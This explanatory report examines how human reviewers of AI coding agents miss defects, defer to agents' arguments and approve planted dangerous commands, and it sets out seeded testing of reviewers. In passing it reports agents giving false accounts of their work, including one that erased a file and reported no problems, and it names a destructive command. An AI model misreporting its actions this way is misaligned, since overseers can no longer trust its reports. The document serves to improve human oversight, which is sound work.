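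The participants found and repaired 28 of 71 silent defects (39 per cent). They did at least one check beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases, including most of those they failed. The researchers traced how far each person got, and the 43 failures break down as follows.

| How far the participant got | Silent defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory tests | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work | 23 |
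| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the one the code had | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect and did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to repair it | 4 |

Two thirds of the failures thus came from people who never tested any particular requirement. In the billing task, the supplied example works whether or not the code handles refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund takes no longer than rerunning that example and exposes the defect at once, because the balance should be zero. What a reviewer checked is therefore the sign of a shortcut. A comment such as "tested with a refund, balance is zero" is evidence of scrutiny, while "ran the tests, all good" could come from any row of the table.

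Asking reviewers how sure they are does not help to identify shortcuts. In 34 of the 43 failures (79 per cent), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.5 in the billing task, where 75 per cent caught the defect, and only slightly lower, at 4.1, in a timetable task where one person in twelve did.

Asking reviewers about effort works better, provided each answer is compared only with the same reviewer's other answers. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. On a five-point scale, they rated their own checking almost a point higher on average for the defect they caught. But participants who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than the rest, so ranking reviewers by how thorough they claim to be would be pointless. A team lead may still learn something by asking a reviewer,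 "Did you look at this one more closely than usual?"

Review time is the most obvious thing to record, and it is informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they did not. Some of the extra time went into repairing the defect after finding it. The difficulty of the task also matters a great deal. People spent 8.7 minutes on the timetable task, where nearly all of them failed, but only 6.1 minutes on the billing task, where most succeeded. A very quick approval is a warning sign when other reviewers take much longer over similar requests, but a reviewer who takes a long time may still miss a defect.

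Activity is a worse guide than time to whether someone is reviewing properly. Participants who resolved a silent defect spent 62 per cent of the task not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed it. Typing speed and mouse movement did not distinguish the two groups, and neither eye tracking nor heart rate gave a reliable signal. A manager therefore can't tell from keystrokes whether people are reviewing properly, and monitoring keystrokes may well teach reviewers to look busy.

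The number of checks can also stay the same while their quality changes. Halfway through the session, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. In the second half, participants resolved 51 per cent of silent defects, up from 28 per cent, although the proportion who made some additional check stayed at about 91 per cent. Some of the improvement may be due to practice. A visible failure by the agent also seemed to increase attention, but only briefly.

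These numbers may not carry over fully to real work. The tasks were short, the participants were between 19 and 35 years old, and one of them admitted to making less effort because nothing was at stake. People who review code for a living may do better. Skill did make a difference, with beginners in Python resolving 17 per cent of silent defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. On the other hand, four of the six tasks contained a defect, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than a reviewer who faces one dangerous request in 2,000. The overall catch rate of 39 per cent is unsuitable for use in a risk assessment, especially as it ranged from 8 to 75 per cent between tasks. The finding that people make plenty of irrelevant checks and feel confident afterwards is more likely to hold elsewhere.

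The amount of work completed can be a misleading sign of its quality. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) studied 20 professionals who thought aloud while working with an agent on a data-science test that a large American company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more finished more of the test, but they were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. People with more expertise were more willing to leave parts unfinished so that they could break the task down and examine what the agent had produced.

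Many of the surface checks in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment relied on somebody else having already checked the work. One participant ran the tests and assumed that the code was correct because they passed. Another "mostly copied the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases", which left the agent to decide what the edge cases were. An agent can find real mistakes in its own work, but its assurance that nothing is wrong is weak evidence. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent reacted to the damage, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 per cent and gave a false account in another 11 per cent. One agent erased a file and then reported that no problems had occurred.

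Reviewers on a team can come to rely on each other in the same way. Suppose one careful reviewer catches 60 per cent of dangerous changes. Two equally careful reviewers working independently would miss only 16 per cent. But if each relaxes because of the other and catches 20 per cent, together they miss 64 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for one careful reviewer alone. An observer can test for this by asking each reviewer separately which parts of the change they examined. If the lists are short, or each reviewer says the other did the checking, the second approval adds little.

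### Taking over the agent's reasons

A reviewer can examine a proposal carefully, find no error in it, and still leave the decision to the agent. This happens when a task can reasonably be done in several ways and the agent argues well for one of them. In the web shop example, the agent might propose to close the shop for two hours while it moves the orders, or to keep the shop open and copy new orders across as they arrive. Closing the shop is simpler, but keeping it open loses no sales, so the choice depends on what the business cares about.

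Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested how often experts leave such choices to the agent. Fifty professional analysts worked with Claude Code to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to extend the service or end it. On the way, they had to make four choices about method. As Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets them out, the analysts had to decide:

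- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs
- whether to compare farms' results after adjusting for their differences, or to compare how results changed over time
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the service
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more

For each participant and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Participants did not know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent was instructed to argue honestly for that option, not to alter the data, and to switch sides if the data clearly favoured the other option.

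The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have matched it about half the time by chance. The result is consistent with the agent determining 72 per cent of the choices and the analysts making the other 28 per cent independently, agreeing with the agent in half of those. Having a view beforehand gave limited protection against the agent's influence. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

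This differs from missing a silent defect because nobody can prove that the analyst chose wrongly. Entering a refund is enough to show that the billing code is wrong, but plenty of competent analysts would choose to measure yield per hectare. A catch rate doesn't measure the problem either, because there was no error to catch. Only the coin toss reveals the deference. It had no bearing on the merits of the two options, so analysts who had weighed both would have chosen the same one however the coin fell, and most did not.

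The analysts were not necessarily lazy. Good arguments should change people's minds, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along. But each analyst heard an advocate for only one side. Even if a judge who heard only the prosecution reached a reasonable verdict in good faith, it would still matter who decided which lawyer could speak.

The agent's influence on the final recommendation was mostly indirect. Its preference about that recommendation had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, however, the agent's randomly assigned preferences alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. A company that lets agents choose the methods but leaves the last decision to a manager may therefore be giving that manager less control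 over the outcome than it thinks.

Taking the agent away would not have improved the analyses either. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, reports serious flaws in method or code in 55 per cent of the analyses done without the agent and 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. *Everything but the Software* (2026) reports that 50 of the 61 analysts recruited used the agent, so 55 per cent probably means six people out of eleven. Even with a group that small, a gap this wide would rarely arise by chance. This shortcut is so hard to argue against largely because the people who deferred most of their judgement calls also did faster and better work.

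An approval is supposed to add a second opinion, but if the analyst's own view settles only about a quarter of the choices, it adds much less than it appears to. The problem grows with scale. Ten analysts with different habits will normally disagree about some methods, so everyone can see that the result depends on the method. If all ten consult the same model and it leans the same way every time, they will mostly agree, and their agreement will hide that dependence.

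The size of the effect in everyday work is uncertain because the researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences and tested only one task with one model. As KIberblick points out, they also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, though flexible analysis is unlikely to explain an effect of 72 percentage points. Ordinary agents may press their views less, in which case reviewers would presumably follow them less often.

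Deference is hard to spot from what reviewers say. The analysts remembered most of their choices correctly, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. A disclosure form with the question "how much did you rely on AI?" would have missed most of this influence.

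Searching for copied text can also mislead. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI system that drafts reports on security alerts for the analysts who have to close them. Analysts who kept the system's recommendation reused a median of 97 per cent of its draft, and those who deleted the recommendation still reused 94 per cent. The latter saved themselves typing but made their own decision. Analysts also overruled the system on most of the 40 alerts it labelled uncertain, closing 26 as harmless and leaving only 12 as uncertain.

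Whether a reviewer ever departs from the agent's choices is a better sign of deference than how much of the agent's wording they keep. A reviewer who has accepted every one of the agent's last fifty judgement calls may be deferring, or may have an agent that knows the project well. To tell which, an observer can ask the reviewer what other option was available and when it would have been better. A reviewer who weighed the matter can usually answer in a sentence. Turner similarly expects data analysts to be able to explain why each choice suits the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives.

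A team can also repeat the coin flip with its own reviewers. It picks a recurring choice where both options are acceptable, such as whether to split a large change into several pull requests, and has the agent argue for one at random. If reviewers tend to approve whichever option the agent argued for, the agent is making that choice. The test takes little effort and does no harm, but the team should tell reviewers in advance that it runs such tests from time to time.

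### Watching only the agent's path

Reviewers who follow every step of an agent's work can still miss things outside those steps. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang et al., 2025) compared agents working alone, people working alone and agents under human supervision on manipulative web pages. The pages were manipulative in the way many commercial sites are, where a pre-ticked box may add a paid extra, or a large bright button may accept terms that the user could refuse through a small grey link.

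The study covered 16 types of manipulative design. The agents often failed to recognise the manipulation, and even when they did, they tended to put finishing the task first. Human supervision improved avoidance of these designs, but it also added to people's mental load. Supervisors concentrated on what the agent was doing and took in less of the rest of the page, an effect the researchers call attentional tunnelling.

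Approval requests probably encourage the same habit, because they direct the reviewer to judge a particular step rather than look for what is missing. Suppose the web shop keeps its refunds in a separate table that the agent never opened. The agent copies the orders, counts them in both databases, finds the numbers match and asks to delete the old database. Every command is correct, and no request mentions refunds because the agent does not know they exist, so a reviewer who approves the commands one at a time will find nothing to object to.

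A reviewer can notice such a gap only by starting from the goal. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did this in a task about merging tags, where the brief required the code to treat capital and small letters alike. The participant noticed that the supplied example did not cover this requirement, tested it, and found that the code failed. Other participants used only the supplied example, which passed.

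An agent can report every step it took and still miss damage that occurred along the way. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that builds a program containing a malicious component from an outside supplier. During the build, the component reads the user's login key and changes the command-line settings. The reviewer sees an ordinary build command, and the agent sees that the build succeeded. Anyone who relies on the agent's account of its steps will also miss what the agent failed to notice.

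An observer can spot this shortcut by comparing the files, pages and records that the agent opened with those that the reviewer opened before approving. If the reviewer opened nothing that the agent hadn't, the review covered only what the agent had chosen to look at. This is normal for a single permission prompt, since a reviewer can't investigate a whole project in six seconds. For a plan, or for a pull request at the end of a night's work, it is a reason to ask the reviewer what the agent might have overlooked.

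## Testing whether reviewers still catch dangerous requests

Measuring how often reviewers catch dangerous requests requires knowing in advance which requests are dangerous. Nobody knows this in everyday work, so the practical method is to plant a request that looks dangerous and see whether the reviewer refuses it. Anthropic did this with more than a thousand people before it made the automatic check the default in Claude Code.

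### The trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study, not in their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

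The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent (95 per cent interval about 12 to 16). The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it allowed. Both stopped 137, and neither stopped 110.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
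| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the check to approve a command would have stopped 943 of the commands, or 89.6 per cent. The check alone stopped 89.0 per cent, so adding a person gained a little over half a percentage point and required somebody's attention at every prompt.

This gain was even smaller because the testers and the check tended to refuse the same commands. If their refusals had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed. They caught 6, a shortfall that chance would rarely produce. The commands that got past the check were probably harder for people to recognise too. Even catching 16 would have raised the joint rate to only 90.5 per cent. The trial did not test the different job of reviewing only the few requests about which a check is unsure.

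Some of the 143 refusals may have had nothing to do with the danger. Claude Code users refuse about 3 per cent of ordinary prompts, mostly to correct the agent's work. If the testers did the same, about 32 of them would have refused whatever the prompt contained, and only about 11 per cent of testers noticed the danger. This estimate is a guess, because Anthropic did not publish how often the testers or the check stopped harmless commands in the trial. Without that information, the check's score is also hard to interpret, since a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent.

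### Why the length of the session explains little

The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This decline, which looks like approval fatigue, explains only about 4 per cent of the misses. If every session had been short enough to keep the testers' refusal rate at 17 per cent, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and missed about 874 instead of 910.

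Some of the decline may reflect which testers reached the later prompts rather than the effect of having approved many prompts. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared. Testers who approve without reading get through prompts faster, so those who had passed 50 prompts may have included more people who never read any.

Anthropic also does not define "early", and attention can collapse quickly. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes an online experiment from 2013 in which people saw the same dialogue box many times in rapid succession before its message changed. Only 14 per cent noticed the change immediately. If "early" means the first twenty prompts, for example, an average of 17 per cent could include a much better performance on the first two or three.

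If the testers were already missing most commands near the start, though, the cause must predate the study or lie in its set-up. Many had presumably approved thousands of prompts before. They also had no code of their own at risk, and could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment needed protecting. Experiments on visual search suggest that such low stakes matter. In both *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed fewer rare targets when they had more reason to find them. A developer guarding real customer data may well do better than 13.6 per cent.

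Other features of the trial bias the result in the opposite direction. People usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. The planted command was also unrelated to the agent's task, whereas in real work a dangerous command often looks like a sensible next step. Nobody knows which of these influences is larger, so a company should not use 13.6 per cent in its own risk assessment.

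Because each tester saw only one planted command, the result also can't show whether one tester in seven reads everything and the rest read nothing, or whether every tester reads about one prompt in seven. Only in the first case could a company hand its approvals to a careful minority. Only repeated tests of the same people can distinguish the two cases.

### When people catch more

Two smaller experiments found much higher catch rates. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests under four prompt designs (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). Yan had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day in which some of its actions exceeded what the user had asked for (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026). One of Yan's groups,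 with 34 people, decided on every action.

| | Anthropic's testers | Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Yan, approval of every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Coding | Reviewing | Reviewing |
| Form of the request | Command | Short description | Plain-language description |
| Requests that deserved refusal | 1 per session | 6 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
| Caught | 13.6% | 45% | 59.6% |
| Acceptable requests refused | Not published | 8.3% | 5.9% |

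The columns differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one difference. But the experiments do show that people reviewing approval requests don't always have low catch rates. Yan's participants stopped most of the overreach while spending an average of only eight seconds on each decision.

They also caught some requests far more often than others. Of the 34 participants, 27 refused to let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling, but only 4 refused an unrequested call to the airport. Few people would consider that call dangerous, and some participants probably welcomed it. A catch rate therefore depends heavily on which requests the tester plants, and two teams can compare their rates only if they use the same ones.

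Hossain and colleagues provide better evidence on whether reviewers miss danger because the request does not reveal it. Participants caught 45 per cent of the unsafe requests when they saw a short description, and 57 per cent when they also saw the exact details of the action. Those who saw the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps caught 68 per cent. Unsafe requests were equally common in all three groups, so the differences must come from what the prompt showed or from chance differences between the groups, which had 20 people each.

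The planted commands that Anthropic called clearly dangerous may not have looked dangerous to every tester, because a command that a security engineer recognizes as dangerous can look like routine cleanup to someone else. For example, `git clean -fdx` permanently deletes every file in a project folder that the version-control system does not track, which can include the only copy of a data set. Nobody showed the testers the same commands again with plenty of time to read them, so it is unknown how many of the 910 misses happened because testers didn't recognize the danger.

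### What happened in real sessions

For its other comparison, Anthropic examined sessions of real work in May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on two ten-point scales, one for how much harm an action did and one for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Deleting rows from a production database rates a 7 for harm. Harm at that level or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the sessions under the automatic check. The rate was higher in the manually approved sessions at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

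These users had real projects to lose, which answers one objection to the trial. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they can differ even when the two modes are equally safe. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 sessions end in serious harm in either mode. If the safety systems flag 160 of 100,000 manual sessions and 417 of 100,000 automatic ones, the shares are 6.3 and 2.4 per cent. Flagging rates could easily differ this much. For instance, a session might be flagged because the check blocked a dangerous command, even though no harm followed.

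Users also chose their own mode, since the check was still optional in May and June. Those who had switched it on may have had more experience or easier tasks. Many who stayed with manual approval had written allow-rules, so some harmful commands in their sessions may never have produced a prompt. But sessions under the check tend to run longer, which gives the agent more opportunities to do harm and makes the 2.4 per cent more impressive.

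Anthropic published neither the number of sessions nor a confidence interval, and it sells the product that did better. The comparison makes it harder to believe that manual approval, as people practise it, is much safer than the check, but it is weak evidence that the check more than halves the harm.

### Why reviewers miss what is in front of them

Psychologists have offered several explanations for missed signals, and they lead to different remedies. The oldest is falling vigilance. Norman Mackworth showed in the 1940s that people who watch for occasional signals detect fewer of them over time. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of AI code review, started from the idea that reviewers decline in a similar way. According to CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, performance often drops within the first 30 minutes, and within five or ten if the task is very demanding.

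Declining vigilance explains the fall from 17 to 5 per cent much better than it explains the low starting point, since people usually detect most signals while they are fresh. The tasks also differ. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the signals in classic vigilance experiments are brief, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the viewer moves on. A permission prompt also stays on the screen, and the agent waits for a response, so a developer whose thoughts drift for a minute can still read it afterwards.

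A second line of research concerns rare targets. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. When the share of images containing a target was cut from 50 to 1 per cent, misses rose from 7 to 30 per cent. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and more often dismiss a target they have looked at directly. The effect is hard to reduce. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed in earlier experiments, including a forced delay before answering and a display of the areas the searcher had not yet looked at.

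People may miss rare targets partly because rarity makes them less vigilant. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of displays, and asked after a quarter of the trials whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the additional misses when the letter was rare. Long runs of displays without the letter seem to bore people, so they think about other things. The evidence depends on participants' own reports of their thoughts, but the explanation fits a developer who is waiting to get back to another task.

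Anthropic's testers missed 86 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for Wolfe's participants. This may be because people in laboratory searches know what they are looking for, while the testers had no particular reason to think there was anything to find. Most developers are in the same position as the testers.

People can become habituated to warnings even when dangerous requests are common. Vance and colleagues followed 102 students for 15 weekdays as they installed phone apps from a store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions that they must not accept, such as recording from the microphone at any time, and they could lose course credit if they accepted too many. The share of risky apps they rejected fell from 87 per cent at the start to 64 per cent by the end.

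More than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, so rarity cannot explain this fall. The rejection rate fell to 55 per cent among students who always saw the same design, but only to 76 per cent among the roughly half of students whose warning kept changing its appearance. Tiredness should have affected both groups alike, so the difference is good evidence of habituation. Each student saw only about 71 warnings in three weeks, while a developer with 200 prompts a day would see that many in a morning.

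The students' attention also recovered somewhat after a day without warnings, and a companion experiment confirmed this with brain scans and eye tracking. But the recovery was incomplete, so a night's rest would not fully restore a habituated reviewer's attention. If the testers arrived with habits from their previous work, habituation can explain both the low early rate and the later decline. Comparing newcomers with heavy users of coding agents would show whether it does.

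Hospitals have a similar problem with the alerts that appear when doctors open a patient's record or prescribe a drug. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed the responses of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received almost 1.3 million reminders in three and a half years. Clinicians became 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one per visit, and 10 per cent less likely with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference.

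Lack of time may still do harm. The number of visits per year is a poor measure of how rushed a clinician was on a particular afternoon, and hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* named time pressure and information overload as contributing factors to alert fatigue. Accepting reminders is also a poor measure of catching dangers, because clinicians often have good reasons to ignore a reminder. The importance of repetition carries over to agents. If an agent asks fifteen times in one task for a permission the reviewer has already given, the reviewer learns to expect nothing new in its requests.

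Ancker and colleagues also looked at six newly introduced reminders and found no decline in acceptance over the following months. This conflicts with a simple account in which people respond less to any message as it is repeated. One possible reason is that each reminder was about a particular patient and often worth acting on, whereas to heed a warning, the students in the app store had to reject the app and find another before they could finish.

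The explanation with the weakest support is decision fatigue, the idea that making decisions uses up some mental resource and makes later decisions worse. In its most famous study, judges granted parole more often in the morning and after meal breaks, but critics have argued that the study greatly overstated the effect. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including one on 605,835 earnings forecasts that found financial analysts were less accurate after issuing many forecasts that day.

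Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more rigorously in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They fixed their method before they obtained the data, which covered 174 nurses and 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of a shift, who had worked for 6.5 hours on average, took calls from the same queue as nurses who had worked for about 36 minutes on average. Decision fatigue should have made the nurses near the end of a shift fall back on their usual rating more often, or rate more cases as urgent to be safe. They did neither to any meaningful degree, and a comparison of calls before and after breaks found no evidence of decision fatigue either. In all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

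In the same data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8 per cent of calls at about eight in the morning and 19.3 per cent at about six in the evening. The evening callers were probably sicker, or had no other clinic open, but the increase could easily be mistaken for an effect of fatigue. A team that sees its approval rate rise in the afternoon should therefore check whether agents are asking for different things at that hour.

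Nurses who take about 21 calls in a shift and give each one their full attention work differently from developers who click through 200 prompts. An urgency rating also has no known right answer, so it can't show whether a nurse missed something. Andersson and colleagues' results therefore don't show that tired reviewers are as good as rested ones. But they make it hard to justify compulsory breaks as the main remedy for careless approval, especially since the testers in Anthropic's trial missed most of the commands while they were still fresh.

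### How airports test their screeners

Airport security staff also look for rare dangers among harmless items, and many airports have used seeded tests for years to measure their catch rate. Software inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, usually for between 1 and 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns immediately whether the item was real or planted. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes seeded tests for people who approve agent actions, because if approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy allows. The planted requests would contain a serious mistake, and the software would block them whatever the reviewer answered.

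Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined how well the airport method works, using data from 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners at one European airport. They compared screeners' scores on the planted images with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who detected more planted images also detected more real items, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with almost 50 per cent higher odds of passing a covert test.

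But the planted images were easier to spot than real items. Screeners found 79 per cent of the items in the covert tests and a larger share of the planted ones, some of which look artificial. The average score also rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the pictures. Seeded tests are therefore better for comparing groups of reviewers, or one group's performance from month to month, than for predicting what share of real dangers reviewers will stop.

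### Running a seeded test on agent approvals

A team can set up a similar test for permission prompts as follows.

1. Collect dangerous actions that the agent could plausibly request in this project, and write a harmless twin for each. If the dangerous request deletes the live order database, the twin deletes yesterday's test copy. Include several kinds of danger, such as deletion, leaked passwords and changes to access rights.
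2. Show the requests to a few experienced colleagues who are in no hurry, and score separately any dangerous request that they cannot tell from its twin.
3. Make the test harmless by construction. As in Anthropic's trial, change only the text that the reviewer sees, and discard the planted command after either answer. The command should also name a decoy folder or database, in case a reviewer copies it into a terminal and runs it by hand.
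4. Let chance choose the place. If the software replaces each prompt with a planted one with a probability of 1 per cent, tests fall throughout the session. Record how many prompts came before each one, and compare early and late results for the same person.
5. Tell reviewers beforehand that tests occur, but not when. Reveal each test straight after the answer, so that nobody spends an hour investigating an incident that did not happen.
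6. Score the refusals of harmless twins along with the catches.

The last step prevents a reviewer from getting a perfect score by refusing everything. Ordinary refusals are no substitute for the twins, because many of them are sensible corrections. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one measure of how well a reviewer tells danger from safety:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)

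Here z converts a rate into standard deviations of the normal distribution, and a reviewer who refuses at random has a d′ of zero. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with the conventional prompt caught 45 per cent of unsafe requests and refused 8.3 per cent of safe ones, which gives a d′ of 1.26. With a fourth design, which stated the consequence of the action, participants caught 76 per cent of unsafe requests but refused 14 per cent of safe ones. Their d′ was 1.77, so they were better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones and were not just refusing more often.

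The result needs an interval, because planted requests are few. For k catches in n tests, a good 95 per cent interval is

(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)

If reviewers catch 6 of 40 dangerous requests, the catch rate is 15 per cent and the interval runs from about 7 to 29 per cent. That is enough to rule out that the team catches half of all dangerous requests, but not to tell whether it is poor or very poor at catching them. If reviewers then catch 12 of 40 with a new prompt design, the rate has doubled, but the difference could still be due to chance. To have an 80 per cent probability of detecting a real rise from 15 to 30 per cent, the team needs about 120 dangerous requests before the change and another 120 after it.

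The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but they aren't if each person takes several. Suppose ten reviewers take four tests each, and results from the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.2. The 40 tests then provide as much information as 40 / (1 + 3 × 0.2) = 25 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 6 and 34 per cent. To judge the team, it is therefore better to test more people than to test the same people more often.

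Judging individual reviewers takes far more data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 images, with more needed in later years, when most screeners scored highly. If a reviewer gets 200 prompts a day and 1 per cent are planted, half of them dangerous, it takes 100 working days to show that reviewer 100 dangerous planted prompts. Missing three out of four is mostly bad luck, and so a poor reason to reprimand someone.

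### How testing changes what reviewers do

Planting dangerous requests also makes them less rare, which can raise the catch rate being measured. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in one display in ten. When the researchers planted 50 additional displays, either spread out or grouped among 250 ordinary ones, and gave feedback on them, the students found more targets in the ordinary displays with hardly any more false alarms. But in a second experiment with two kinds of target, the students improved mainly at finding the kind they had seen most often in the planted displays. A team that plants only deletion commands may therefore train its reviewers to notice deletions but overlook a leaked password.

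The benefit is also uncertain. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which bursts of frequent targets raised detection but also false alarms, which is another reason to include the harmless twins. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases in simulated breast screening did not improve detection over having two people check each image.

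Frequent tests can also lead reviewers to treat danger as a game. With one planted danger in 200 prompts and one real danger in 2,000, ten out of every eleven dangerous requests are tests, and reviewers may work this out. They therefore need a rule to refuse anything suspicious, even if they are sure it is a test. The software should not tell reviewers that an ordinary request was not a test, because they could take this to mean it was safe. Buser and colleagues warn of the same misunderstanding among screeners, and recommend that airports continue covert tests as well.

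Once the tests are running, a team can change one condition for a randomly chosen half of its reviewers to find out why reviewers miss dangerous requests.

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Vary the look of the prompt, but not its content | The catch rate rises although reviewers have no new information |
| Rarity | Plant dangerous requests more often | Reviewers also catch more of the kinds that the team plants only occasionally |
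| Unreadable commands | Add a sentence on what the command will do | The catch rate rises most for commands that unhurried colleagues misjudged |
| Lack of time | Set aside working time for review | Reviewers take longer over each prompt and catch more |
| Falling vigilance | Split long sessions into short ones | The catch rate rises late in the day but not at the start |

If ten reviewers each get one dangerous test request per working day, the team will have the 240 results for one such comparison in about five weeks. It will take somewhat longer once the team accounts for testing the same people repeatedly. Unreadable commands are the best place to start, because step 2 of the procedure already shows whether they are a problem.

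## Tracking whether scrutiny falls over months

A seeded test measures the catch rate over a few weeks, but reviewers can also become less careful over many months, too gradually for them or their colleagues to notice. Most of the evidence on such changes comes from pull requests, because GitHub, which hosts many software projects, records who reviewed each request, when, and with what comments.

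### What to record for each reviewer

| What to record | How to measure it | Why it can mislead on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Share of first reviews that approve the change | It rises if the agent improves, and also if the reviewer stops checking |
| Comments | Number per review and per thousand changed lines | Good code leaves less to comment on |
| Active reading time | Time with the change open on screen, without long pauses | Experienced reviewers need less time |
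| Waiting time | Time from the request until the reviewer opens it | It describes the queue, not the reading that follows |
| Later defects | Share of approved changes that somebody has to fix or undo within 60 days | It depends on how many faults arrive as well as how many the reviewer misses |

Later defects look like the decisive series, but they have two causes:

faults that get through = faults that arrive × share that the reviewer misses

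Suppose 20 per cent of an agent's changes are faulty and the reviewer misses 40 per cent of those, so 8 per cent of all changes are faulty and get through. A year later, only 8 per cent of the agent's changes are faulty, but the reviewer misses 80 per cent of them. The faulty changes that get through have fallen to 6.4 per cent of all changes, even though the reviewer catches a much smaller share of the faulty ones. To separate the agent's improvement from the reviewer's decline, a team has to measure one of them independently. It can run seeded tests, or have a colleague examine a random sample of the changes as the agent submitted them.

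Counting later defects also takes work. The count could follow the method of *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), which searched for follow-up fixes to agents' merged pull requests, verified the candidates, and compared the results with human-written pull requests under the same conditions. Knowing that a change was merged can't replace this count. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which a merge indicated little about the quality of the code afterwards.

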